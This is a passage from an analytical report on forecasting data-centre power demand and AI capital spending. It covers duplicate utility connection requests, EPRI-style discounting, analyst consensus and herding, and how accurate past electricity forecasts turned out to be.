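The second method's sum is still three times too high, even though the method looks cautious. To use the third, each utility has to know about the other two applications. They usually don't, because the industry treats connection requests as confidential business information, according to the World Resources Institute. Georgia Power, a partial exception, publishes a quarterly list of the commercial projects above 115 MW that are seeking a contract with it, with each project's size, status, planned start date and expected growth in demand. If neighbouring utilities did the same, planners could look for projects with matching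 details.

Three utilities that raise their forecasts in the same year may therefore be reacting to one developer, and national totals may count the same project more than once. Grid Strategies added up US utilities' forecasts of five-year growth in peak demand. The total rose from 38 GW in the 2023 forecasts to 128 GW in 2024 and the 166 GW reported earlier for 2025. These figures cover all electricity demand, not only data centres. Some of the increase reflects real construction, but the totals don't show how much is duplication.

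AEP Ohio's queue fell 57% under new conditions, from 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that speculative and duplicate requests can make up a large part of a queue. The 17 GW that disappeared is about as much as all of Oregon's power plants can generate, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But some developers may have withdrawn because they lacked money or moved a real project to another state, so it would be wrong to cut every utility's queue by 57% on this evidence.

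The record is longer for power plants. Wind, solar and storage developers also apply in several places at once, and *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* reports that less than a quarter of the projects in their queues have historically reached operation. The share for data centres may be higher or lower, because they face different costs and delays.

Adding up requests can also miss real demand. S&P Global made a US forecast in 2024 by adding utilities' forecasts to existing demand. Kamiya and Coroamă point out that this method may count some projects twice but leaves out projects that developers haven't yet proposed. This omission gets worse the further ahead the forecast extends.

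Chip supply provides a check that doesn't depend on the queues. London Economics calculated that the United States would need 90% of the world's chips to equip all the announced capacity. If it buys 72% in future, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of its past share of AI compute, it could equip only about 80% of that capacity. The 80% is approximate because the two percentages don't measure exactly the same thing, and it is an upper limit because projects can fail for many reasons other than a lack of chips.

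### Turning requests into a forecast

Planners can reduce these errors by discounting the requests. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, considers past delays, the share of expected load now in operation, and how quickly demand grows after a project connects. EPRI's scenarios instead apply a different percentage to each stage of development. The middle scenario assumes all projects under construction will be running by 2030, along with 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning.

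The following example applies EPRI's percentages to an invented region with 40 GW of requests. A planner first finds that 12 GW are duplicates, mostly in early planning. EPRI's low scenario includes "most" projects under construction, so the example uses 90%.

| Stage | Requests | Without duplicates | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 4 GW | 4 GW | 3.6 GW | 4 GW | 4 GW |
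| Advanced planning | 10 GW | 8 GW | 2 GW | 6 GW | 8 GW |
| Early planning | 26 GW | 16 GW | 0 GW | 1.6 GW | 4.8 GW |
| Total | 40 GW | 28 GW | 5.6 GW | 11.6 GW | 16.8 GW |

These totals still overstate demand in 2030. EPRI notes that new data centres take several years to reach full use and that their peak demand is typically well below their stated maximum. If the region's sites reach 70% of their requested capacity by 2030, the middle forecast falls to 8.1 GW, about a fifth of the 40 GW of requests the planner began with. The low scenario falls to 3.9 GW and the high one to 11.8 GW.

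In this example, the percentages matter more than the duplicates. Leaving in all the duplicates would have raised the middle forecast from 8.1 GW to 9.9 GW. The difference is small because most of the duplicates were in early planning, where EPRI's middle scenario counts only 10% of the capacity. EPRI chose these percentages to define scenarios, so a planner who wants a probabilistic forecast needs evidence that they fit the region.

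Past completion rates can provide that evidence, but they are easy to misuse. Suppose a utility received 100 requests for 50 separate projects of equal size, and developers built 20 of the projects. The completion rate is 20% per request but 40% per project. A planner who removes the duplicates from a new list and then applies the 20% rate discounts for duplication twice, so the forecast is half as large as it should be.

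A change in the rules can make an old completion rate misleading too. Suppose 9 GW of AEP Ohio's original 30 GW queue, or 30%, was always going to be built. If all 9 GW stayed in the queue after the new conditions reduced it to 13 GW, the completion rate would be 69%. Applying the old 30% rate to the shorter queue would give a forecast of only 3.9 GW.

EPRI's *DCFlex Deliverables* describes a framework, published in October 2026, for turning connection requests into regional forecasts. It covers whether projects get built, when they connect and how much of their requested power they use. It could make utilities' forecasts easier to compare. But if many utilities adopted the same completion rates without checking them against their own records, their forecasts would share another input, and an error in those rates would affect them all.

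## Is the Wall Street consensus on AI spending a set of independent views?

Dozens of analysts contribute to the Wall Street consensus on AI spending, but it behaves much like a single forecast. Most of them change their forecasts at the same time, after the largest cloud companies announce their plans, and their average forecast at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026 was far too low. The latest consensus is that these companies will spend $1.395 trillion on capex in 2027, according to Freedom Bunker's *What Happens To S&P Earnings When AI CapEx Stops Growing?* (2026), citing a Goldman Sachs note.

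### How analysts' forecasts become a consensus

Analysts at banks and brokerages each follow a group of companies and forecast their financial results, including capex. Data companies such as FactSet and Bloomberg collect these forecasts and publish the mean or the median. S&P Global (2026), for example, reported in April that analysts expected Microsoft's capex to double from $65 billion in fiscal 2025 to $130 billion in fiscal 2027.

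The consensus figure depends on whose forecasts the data company includes. In August 2026, Mint (2026) carried an analysis by the financial magazine Barron's that put the consensus for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $301 billion for fiscal 2027. That month I/O Fund, an investment firm, cited a consensus of $284.8 billion from another data provider.

Analysts revise most heavily after a company gives guidance, meaning its own public estimate of what it will spend. Suppose five analysts forecast a company's capex for next year, and the company then announces that it will spend $195 to $205 billion:

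| Analyst | Before the guidance | After the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A | $150 billion | $200 billion |
| B | $160 billion | $200 billion |
| C | $165 billion | $202 billion |
| D | $170 billion | $205 billion |
| E | $180 billion | $180 billion (not yet updated) |
| Mean | $165 billion | $197 billion |
| Median | $165 billion | $200 billion |

The five forecasters may have held different views before the announcement. Afterwards, four of them are close to repeating the company's plan, and E differs only because her forecast is out of date.

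The consensus for 2026 moved in much this way. The table combines figures from Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025), LongPort's *$667 billion frenzy! Giant AI spending approaches its peak* and Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026):

| Date | Consensus capex for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start of the third-quarter earnings season, autumn 2025 | $465 billion |
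| Mid-December 2025 | $527 billion |
| Start of the fourth-quarter earnings season, early 2026 | $540 billion |
| March 2026 | $667 billion |
| August 2026 | $794 billion |

The consensus rose by $62 billion over the first of these earnings seasons and by $127 billion over the next, but by only $13 billion in the weeks between them. LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026) reports that during the second season Meta announced spending of about $125 billion, Alphabet about $180 billion and Amazon $200 billion. These three companies' announcements therefore explain much of the apparent shift in Wall Street's views.

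Analysts who follow company guidance also share its omissions, such as leased data centres, which companies usually don't count as capex. 张 reports in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元* that Morgan Stanley added leases to its forecast for a wider group of cloud companies, which raised the 2027 total by about 14%, to $1.58 trillion.

### Why capex matters for forecasts of compute

Capex is a convenient starting point for forecasts of compute and power because companies publish it every quarter, whereas outsiders have to estimate how many chips they own. Any error in the capex forecast carries over into the forecasts of compute and power. For example, EPRI's lowest projection for the world's AI data centres assumed that capex would grow by 5% a year, but in 2026 it is on course to roughly double.

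Analysts' forecasts of chip sales feed into capacity forecasts too. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, start from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and work out the buildings and power that the chips would need. Their assumptions imply that an extra $100 billion of Nvidia revenue adds about 6 GW:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Nvidia receives 75% of spending on computing hardware | $133 billion of hardware |
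| Each chip costs $80,500, including its share of the server | 1.66 million chips |
| Each chip draws 3 kW | 5.0 GW |
| Cooling and other overheads add 20% | 6.0 GW |

Lee and Greenbaum present this as a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast. A planner would learn little from checking the result against a capacity forecast built from hyperscalers' capex, because much of Nvidia's revenue comes from that capex.

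Higher capex doesn't always mean more compute. In July 2026 Morgan Stanley raised its 2027 forecast for five companies by 9%, to about $1.2 trillion, mainly because hardware had become more expensive. 莊 reports in *大摩看好AI軍備競賽！五大雲端巨頭2028年資本支出衝1.4兆美元、「這家公司」仍是首選* that the bank puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $35 billion with Nvidia's GB200 systems, $49 billion with its newer Vera Rubin systems and $20 billion with Amazon's Trainium3 chips. So $100 billion could buy between 2 and 5 GW depending on the system, and computing power per gigawatt would also vary.

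### Three years of forecasts that were too low

Goldman Sachs found that the consensus at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of roughly 20% for the year, and that actual growth exceeded 50% both times. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals, which make it possible to estimate the size of the misses:

| Year | Growth expected at the start of the year | Growth that followed | Spending above the forecast |
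|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20% | 56% | about 30% |
| 2025 | about 20% | 73% | about 44% |
| 2026 | about 31% | about 93%, if August's consensus is right | about 47% |

The 2026 row uses the consensus figures from the earlier table and the 2025 total that LongPort's growth rate implies. The sources may cover slightly different sets of companies, but not different enough to explain errors this large.

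Forecasts made further ahead have changed even more. By August 2026, consensus forecasts of fiscal 2027 capex at five companies had risen by an average of 183% from the first estimates, according to the Barron's analysis in Mint. The increases were 266% for Alphabet, 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft. The average revision over the past decade was 33%. These figures measure revisions, not forecast errors, because the companies had not yet reported full-year spending for fiscal 2027.

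AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, but the consensus forecast for 2027 spending kept rising. It was about $1.1 trillion in late September, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs*, and $1.395 trillion in early December, when shares in AI infrastructure companies were 22% below their early October level. The December figure may cover a slightly wider group of companies, since its total for 2025 is $432 billion and the earlier figures imply about $412 billion. For Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone, the forecast rose less, by about 11%, from $934.5 billion in August (I/O Fund) to more than $1.04 trillion in November (NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?*).

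Other forecasters also raised their numbers that autumn. The market-research firm TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The bank UBS raised its forecast for 2027 AI capex to $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.

One would expect this if analysts follow companies more than share prices. Alphabet kept its 2026 plan unchanged and said capex would rise markedly in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Investors seem more worried about 2028, for which the consensus is $1.482 trillion, only 6% above 2027.

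### What errors in the same direction can show

The misses rule out the possibility that the analysts' errors were independent and averaged zero. If 40 analysts each had a typical error of 20% and their errors were independent, their average would typically be off by about 3%. In 2024 the consensus was about 23% below actual spending, more than seven times as much. The analysts must have shared most of their error, so the effective number of forecasts was far below 40.

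But a shared error can have several causes:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from capex forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts rely on company guidance | Forecasts jump together when companies report | The 2026 consensus rose mostly during earnings seasons |
| Analysts are habitually cautious about capex | Forecasts start too low even in ordinary years | The average revision over the past decade was upwards, by 33% |
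| Analysts herd | Each publishes a number closer to the consensus than she believes | Nobody can tell from the average alone |
| Nobody could have foreseen the boom | The companies are surprised too, and later errors go in either direction | Companies raised their own plans, but the consensus was too low three years in a row |

Company guidance explains the timing of the revisions well, but it explains less about forecasts two or more years ahead, because companies often give no figure for those years. Analysts then have to make their own assumptions, and they seem to expect growth to fall back to about 20%. In June 2026 the consensus implied growth of 22% in 2027, after 84% in 2026, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*.

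If analysts forecast capex too low out of caution, that caution is specific to capex, because they tend to forecast profits too high. Freedom Bunker reports that over the past 35 years, profits of companies in the S&P 500 share index have typically come in 5–10% below what analysts expected two years earlier.

Part of the error must have come from surprise, because the companies underestimated their own spending. In February, Alphabet planned to spend about $180 billion in 2026. It later raised that to up to $190 billion, and by July to as much as $205 billion. However, a forecaster who uses all the available information should be too high about as often as too low. Three low forecasts in a row are only weak evidence of bias, since they would happen one time in eight if high and low were equally likely each year. But the steady rise within 2026 also suggests bias. The economist William Nordhaus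 argued in 1987 that efficient forecasts should not keep moving in the same direction, because a forecaster who expects to raise her number next month should raise it now.

These data fit a mixture of company guidance, analysts' caution and surprise, but don't show how much each contributed. A planner therefore shouldn't just add 40% to the next consensus. Analysts who predict a slowdown every year will eventually be right, and in that year adding 40% would make a good forecast much worse.

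### Do analysts herd?

An analyst can have good reason to follow other analysts even when doing so makes forecasts worse. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, models managers whose employers don't know how able they are. Able managers tend to receive similar information because it reflects the truth, while less able ones receive random noise. Agreeing with others therefore makes a manager look able, so she may ignore her own evidence to avoid standing out.

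The same reasoning applies to analysts. Suppose an analyst believes that capex will be $1.4 trillion when the consensus is $1.1 trillion. She alone will look foolish if she publishes her own figure and the consensus proves right, but if she publishes the consensus figure and it proves too low, everyone else will have been wrong too.

Rewards can also push analysts' forecasts apart. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters competing to be the most accurate have a reason to exaggerate their differences, because they have to share the credit for a correct forecast with anyone else who made it.

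Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati tested which tendency is stronger in *Who Herds?* (2006). Suppose that the consensus is $100 billion and an analyst privately expects $120 billion. If she publishes that number, the result should be above it about half the time. If she herds and publishes $110 billion, the result will be above her forecast more than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes $130 billion, it will be below her forecast more than half the time. The test combines two shares:

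statistic = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low)

A value below 50% indicates herding and a value above 50% indicates exaggeration. Averaging the two shares helps to cancel out surprises that affect everyone, as these invented results show:

| Year | Above-consensus forecasts that were too high | Below-consensus forecasts that were too low | Statistic |
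|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, analysts exaggerate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mild boom, analysts exaggerate equally | 45% | 75% | 60% |
| Spending exceeds every forecast | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati applied the test to analysts' forecasts of company profits and found that analysts tended to exaggerate, moving too far from the consensus in the direction of their own information. This is a good reason not to assume that analysts herd whenever they agree. But analysts who exaggerate are not necessarily independent, because they can all start from the same guidance and then overstate small differences. The spread of their forecasts would then look more informative than it is.

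The test would probably reveal little about capex forecasts since 2024. Spending was so far above the consensus that it may have exceeded almost every individual forecast. If so, the statistic would be close to 50% whether analysts herded, exaggerated or did neither, as the last row shows. The test would be much more useful in a year when actual spending falls among the forecasts.

The timing of revisions gives a little more evidence that analysts respond to guidance rather than copy one another. If they mainly copied, the consensus should keep drifting between earnings seasons as slower analysts caught up, but it moved by only $13 billion in the quiet weeks before the fourth-quarter season. This doesn't rule out herding, because analysts who herd might also wait for guidance before revising their forecasts.

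### Banks that criticise the consensus

*Goldman Sachs says the AI boom is bigger than investors think* (Tan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Goldman Sachs called the consensus forecast of about $920 billion for 2027 "too conservative" and forecast roughly $1.1 trillion. *大摩：全球云资本开支2027年料激增29% 算力饥渴下四大巨头产能全线告急* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that in August Morgan Stanley made the same criticism of the consensus, which by the bank's count had reached $1.2 trillion, and suggested that spending could reach $1.4 trillion.

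Both banks also employ analysts whose forecasts go into such averages. A single bank has little influence on the result. If one of 40 contributors raises its forecast by $180 billion, the mean rises by $4.5 billion and the median may not move at all. But if most contributors think an up-to-date mean is far too low, either some of them are publishing less than they believe or a few very low forecasts are pulling the mean down.

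At Goldman Sachs, the criticism came from strategists who study the whole stock market, while other analysts forecast each company. The company analysts also forecast too little spending. In November 2025 they expected capex of $552 billion in 2026, according to Reportify's *Americas Data Centers* (2025). That was slightly above the December consensus of $527 billion, but far below the roughly $800 billion that, by the following summer, the companies were on course to spend.

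The strategists also used a different method. They reportedly reached $1.1 trillion by assuming that AI investment would grow to 2–3% of GDP, as investment in railways and cars once did. They based their $1.4 trillion upper case on how much cash the companies generate and how much the bond market could lend them. Their forecast is therefore more useful than another company-by-company estimate would be, although the GDP range is wide and depends on which past booms they chose.

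By late September the consensus had reached $1.1 trillion, and Goldman Sachs had raised its own forecast to $1.2 trillion. The strategists had correctly predicted how other analysts would revise their forecasts, but their view of spending itself can't be checked until the companies report their 2027 results.

### What commercial interests can and can't explain

Many of the people who publish these forecasts benefit from AI spending. Goldman Sachs discloses in a research report by Schneider, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) that it does business with companies it covers and seeks to do more. The bank also expects the four largest hyperscalers to spend $5.3 trillion on capex between 2025 and 2030 and to fund part of it through public and private capital markets, according to Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026). Banks earn fees for arranging such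 financing.

Chip sellers have a more direct interest. The Stack's *Jensen Huang* reports that Nvidia's chief executive defended hyperscalers' AI investment as "really misunderstood", after a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre business took in $51.2 billion. Data-centre developers also gain from high forecasts, which help them persuade lenders and utilities that tenants will fill their buildings.

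If these interests had determined the consensus, it should have been too high, but it was too low. A desire to flatter the companies they cover could explain why analysts forecast too little capex, since lower capex makes a company's future cash flow look better. That would also fit their overoptimistic profit forecasts. But if the same interest can explain both high and low forecasts, knowing about it doesn't tell us which way to correct them.

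Firms with similar interests also disagree. Jefferies, an investment bank like Goldman Sachs, doubts that investors will keep financing the boom and points to rising borrowing costs for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta since October, NDTV Profit reports. Moody's, a rating agency that earns fees from bond issuers, expects six companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 but warns that financing costs could eventually slow them down, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

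A better test would compare forecasts of the same company's capex, made on the same date, by analysts whose banks arrange its borrowing and by analysts whose firms don't. A consistent gap between the two groups would suggest that the banks' interests affect their analysts' forecasts, and the company's accounts would later show which group was closer.

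## How accurate have these forecasts been, and has agreement been a sign of accuracy?

Forecasts of data-centre electricity use have missed badly in both directions, usually because forecasters assumed that the latest trend would continue. Groups of estimates that agreed closely were more accurate, but only four cases allow this comparison, and better methods could explain both the agreement and the accuracy.

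### Forecasts that were too high

Around 1970, planners in the US Pacific Northwest expected electricity demand to grow 7% a year, which would double it every ten years. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, blames the forecasting errors of that decade on "assumption drag", meaning that forecasters kept their old assumptions even though economic growth had slowed and industry had changed. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the utility's bonds lost nearly 90% of their value after it announced in July 1983 that it could not pay for its nuclear plants, and settlements took another decade.

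In 1999 a *Forbes* article titled "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming" predicted that computers and the internet would use half of US electricity within a decade. Kamiya and Coroamă report that data centres used almost 2% in 2008. That figure excludes home and office computers, but those can't account for the difference. In his talk *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey (2026) says all computers were claimed at the time to use 13% of US electricity already, when the true figure was 3%. Reaching 50% would have taken about a fourfold increase from 13%, but a 17-fold increase from 3%.

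The next forecasts used better data on current use but still overestimated growth. US data-centre electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005. Koomey (2011), in *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*, estimated that it then grew by only 36% in five years, leaving it well below the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2007 forecast. Growth slowed mainly because companies installed fewer servers than the agency had predicted. The agency had already expected them to make their equipment more efficient.

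The largest error in a well-known academic forecast came from Andrae and Edler (2015), who put the world's data-centre electricity use in 2020 as high as 1,200 TWh. They multiplied expected internet traffic by the electricity needed per unit of traffic. Traffic grew almost 20-fold in a decade, according to Mytton's *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates*. But electricity use rose by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, so electricity per unit of traffic must have fallen by roughly 95%. Traffic is also a poor guide to the amount of computing that servers do.

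Mytton considers two estimates of actual use in 2020 credible, 196 and 400 TWh. They differ mainly in whether they include cryptocurrency mining and in the assumed amount of work that had moved to efficient cloud data centres. Andrae and Edler's highest figure for 2020 was therefore three to six times actual use. In 2020 Andrae cut the "expected" forecast for 2030 from 2,967 to 974 TWh, but by then newspapers had widely repeated the old numbers. The new figure happens to be close to the IEA's current forecast of 950 TWh, although in 2020 Andrae could not have foreseen today's sales of AI chips.

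### Forecasts that were too low

In 2016 a Berkeley team led by Arman Shehabi, which included Smith, expected US data centres to use about 73 TWh in 2020, 4% more than its estimate of 70 TWh for 2014. The team also modelled efficiency measures that would have cut the 2020 figure by up to 45%, to about 40 TWh. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that use had already reached 76 TWh in 2018 and rose to 176 TWh in 2023. The 2016 scenarios did not account for the rise of AI servers.

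The 2016 forecast was worse than its total for 2020 suggests, because it started too high and grew too slowly, and the two errors partly cancelled out. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026) puts data centres at about 2% of US electricity in 2020, which is roughly 80 TWh, so the forecast of 73 TWh was only 9% too low. But Berkeley Lab has since reduced its estimate for 2014 to 58 TWh. Starting from 58 TWh with the same growth rate, the 2016 team would have forecast 60 TWh for 2020, which is 25% too low.

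Each of these forecasts extended a recent trend that then changed:

| Recent trend | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in the Pacific Northwest grew 7% a year | 7% a year | Much slower growth |
| US data-centre use doubled from 2000 to 2005 | Continued rapid growth to 2010 | Growth of 36%, which Berkeley later revised to 24% |
| Internet traffic grew rapidly | Up to 1,200 TWh worldwide in 2020 | 196–400 TWh |
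| US data-centre use was nearly flat from 2010 to 2014 | 73 TWh in 2020, 4% above 2014 | About 80 TWh, almost 40% above the revised figure for 2014 |

This record doesn't show whether today's forecasts are too high or too low. But if today's steep growth slows, as earlier growth trends did, forecasts that extend it will be too high.

Recent capacity forecasts have so far been too low. BloombergNEF counted 47 GW in the United States at the end of 2025, 16% more than it had forecast, so the forecast must have been about 41 GW. Texas had the largest gap, 8.9 GW against a forecast of 7.4 GW, Utility Dive reports. If the 41 GW came from the December 2025 outlook, published a month before the year ended, BloombergNEF had mostly miscounted existing data centres rather than misjudged construction.

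### What the latest checks show

BloombergNEF and EPRI have made large upward revisions, while Berkeley and the IEA have barely changed their forecasts:

| Forecaster | Quantity | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | US capacity in 2030 | 78 GW (December 2025) | 118 GW (July 2026) | +52% |
| EPRI, highest scenario | US electricity use in 2030 | 403 TWh (2024) | 790 TWh (2026) | +96% |
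| Berkeley | US electricity use in 2028 | 325–580 TWh (2024) | 464 TWh (2026) | +3%, from the middle of the range |
| IEA | World electricity use in 2030 | 945 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh (2026) | +0.5% |

BloombergNEF's longer-range forecast has changed even more, growing 2.5-fold in 15 months. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* reports that the figure for 2035 rose from roughly 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December and 194 GW in July 2026.

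EPRI describes its new range as about 60% higher than its 2024 scenarios, but the highest scenario almost doubled. The new low scenario, at 380 TWh, is only slightly below the old highest one, so a planner who assumed the 2024 range covered every plausible outcome would have left out nearly all of the new range. The 2024 figure in the table comes from Energy Central.

Berkeley can check one year of its 2024 forecast. Smith and colleagues now estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the range the lab had published for that year. BloombergNEF, by contrast, found more capacity than it had expected. Both findings can be right, because they cover different years and a new data centre can take several years to fill with working servers.

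The IEA reports that the world's data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, in line with its projections. This is some evidence for its 2030 forecast, but one year is a short test. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a blog post by a reviewer of the agency's 2025 report, the only significant revision was a lower "lift-off" scenario for the next few years, but an unchanged forecast isn't necessarily accurate.

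ERCOT also set the discounts it applies to requested load in Texas by checking past forecasts. RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports that large customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centres reached about half the load they had requested. ERCOT now assumes a 180-day delay for contracted projects and counts half of the requested load. A 1 GW data centre due in January 2030 therefore enters the forecast as 0.5 GW from about July.

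All these checks depend on estimates of what happened, and those estimates can differ as much as the forecasts do. Berkeley estimates that US data centres used 234 TWh of electricity in 2025, while S&P Global estimates 366 TWh. A forecast of 300 TWh would have been 28% too high by the first estimate and 18% too low by the second. A fair check uses the forecaster's definition and, ideally, the same source for the starting figure and the outcome.

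### Did forecasts that agreed do better?

To test the link between agreement and accuracy, a researcher needs several groups of forecasts. For each group, she records how far apart the forecasts were and, once the outcome is known, how far their average was from it. If agreement is a sign of accuracy, the groups with the smallest spreads should also have the smallest errors.

The published record allows only a rough version. Kamiya and Coroamă sorted estimates of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2023 by method. Their own best estimate from company data was about 340 TWh, which can serve as the outcome. Berkeley's 2016 scenarios for the United States provide a fourth group:

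| Group | Range | Highest ÷ lowest | Central figure | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 2023, extrapolated from traffic or similar trends | Under 200 to about 2,000 TWh | More than 10 | 790 TWh | 340 TWh | 132% too high |
| World 2023, bottom-up models | 210–500 TWh | 2.4 | 390 TWh | 340 TWh | 15% too high |
| World 2023, mixed methods | 255–525 TWh | 2.1 | 365 TWh | 340 TWh | 7% too high |
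| US 2020, Berkeley's 2016 scenarios | 40–73 TWh | 1.8 | 73 TWh | About 80 TWh | 9% too low |

The group with by far the widest spread also had by far the largest error. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Ranking the groups by spread and by error gives the same order except that the last two swap places:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 60 = 0.8

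This correlation is weak evidence of a relationship, because four groups can be ranked in only 24 orders, and four of those would give a correlation of at least 0.8. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation this high one time in six. The result also depends on which Berkeley figure is treated as central. The table uses the scenario that continued current trends. If it used the midpoint of the range instead, about 57 TWh, the error would be 29% and the correlation would fall to 0.4.

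The groups have other weaknesses as evidence. Three of them share an outcome. Researchers made many of the estimates for 2023 after the year had ended, so those were not forecasts. The Berkeley range comes from one team's scenarios, not from separate forecasters. The gap between the highest and lowest values also tends to widen as a group gets larger, even if its members are no less accurate.

The forecasting method may also be a better sign of accuracy than agreement is. Extrapolations from traffic disagreed widely because small changes in the assumed growth or efficiency compound over many years, and the same compounding made their average wrong. Bottom-up models agreed more closely, partly because they started from counts of real equipment. A planner could have identified the weaker group from the forecasters' methods, without measuring the spread of their forecasts.

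Close agreement between forecasts also didn't mean that the range of possible outcomes was narrow. Berkeley's 2016 scenarios had the smallest spread of the four groups, and the outcome was above all of them. The scenarios assumed different gains in data-centre efficiency, but none included a new kind of demand. In the Pacific Northwest, several forecasts used the same assumption about growth to predict serious shortages by the 1980s, and all of them were wrong. The table leaves out that case because including it would require the individual forecasts. It also leaves out Wall Street's capex forecasts, which were too low three years in a row, because the published averages don't show how closely the analysts agreed.

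A convincing test would need many more cases. If the true correlation between spread and error were 0.5, a researcher would need about 29 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Yearly forecasts of data-centre capacity would take decades to provide that many, and neighbouring years are not independent, because one boom or recession can affect several. Forecasts for individual states, companies and quarters would provide cases faster, but these also tend to rise and fall together.

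### When many forecasters revise upwards at once

BloombergNEF notes that most public forecasts of US data-centre capacity rose in the past year. The forecasters may all have learned something true about demand or responded to the same misleading information.

Suppose developers announce another 100 GW of projects, and two forecasters each raise their 2030 forecast by 40 GW because they expect 40% of that capacity to be running by then. Both revisions are correct if developers complete 40 GW by 2030, but 25 GW too high if they complete only 15 GW. The forecasts look the same in either case until 2030.

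BloombergNEF's own revision was similar in size. Its list of announced projects grew by 101 GW between December and July, and its forecast for 2030 rose by about 40 GW. Part of the rise in the forecast came from correcting the starting point. If the December outlook began from 41 GW, it expected capacity to grow 1.9-fold by 2030. The same growth from the actual 47 GW gives about 90 GW, roughly 12 GW more than the December forecast. The other 28 GW came from expecting faster growth.

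The first part clearly reflects learning, because the data centres exist and can be counted. The second part is less certain. Latitude Media reports that BloombergNEF's previous increase, in December 2025, came mainly from projects that had joined the queue early to secure power, while the capacity under construction stayed about the same. Developers who have never built a data centre account for 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined 87 GW.

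The project lists may also overstate growth in demand. The two forecasters with large revisions now count projects, while the two with small revisions count equipment, and if demand had risen as much as the project lists suggest, chip orders should have risen too. But the comparison is imperfect. EPRI used assumed growth rates in 2024 and project lists in 2026, so some of its increase may come from the new method. The IEA's figure covers the whole world, and Berkeley's small change is the net result of larger changes that offset each other.

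The direction of the revisions is also a warning sign, because efficient forecasts should not keep moving the same way, as Nordhaus argued. BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2035 twice in a row. The firm may have been slow to accept how fast the industry was growing. In December 2025 its forecast was still below those of Goldman Sachs, Boston Consulting Group and McKinsey, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). By July its analysts placed their 2030 forecast in the middle of outside estimates. BloombergNEF would have moved in this direction whether it was learning late or copying its rivals.

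Tracking the newly added projects would help settle the question well before 2030. If the early-stage projects that raised the December forecast begin construction at the rate BloombergNEF assumed, the revision probably reflected learning. If they stall in several states at once, other forecasts that relied on similar projects are probably too high as well.

### Is this another exaggeration?

Koomey, who has studied computers' electricity use for decades, thinks the pattern of exaggeration is repeating. In the August 2026 talk, he said standard US forecasts were likely to be at the high end of what will happen. Utilities and technology companies both have reasons to overstate demand. Utilities earn money from new investment and fear blackouts more than unnecessary costs, while technology companies want power available in case they need it. Shehabi and colleagues cite research that found utilities'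 forecasts have consistently been too high.

Koomey's technical argument is that people underestimate efficiency:

electricity use = computations ÷ computations per kWh

If computing grows tenfold, electricity use doubles if efficiency grows fivefold but falls by 17% if efficiency grows twelvefold. Smaller AI models, specialised chips and less precise arithmetic could raise efficiency, and higher prices for AI services could slow the growth in computing. Koomey doesn't claim to know the outcome and wants planners to consider scenarios in which AI's electricity use eventually declines.

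The energy analyst Amory Lovins also compares the present with 1999. His *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025) warns of a "12-figure overbuild", or at least $100 billion of unnecessary investment. The energy non-profit RMI cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis which found that more than 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for completion in 2027 was not yet under construction.

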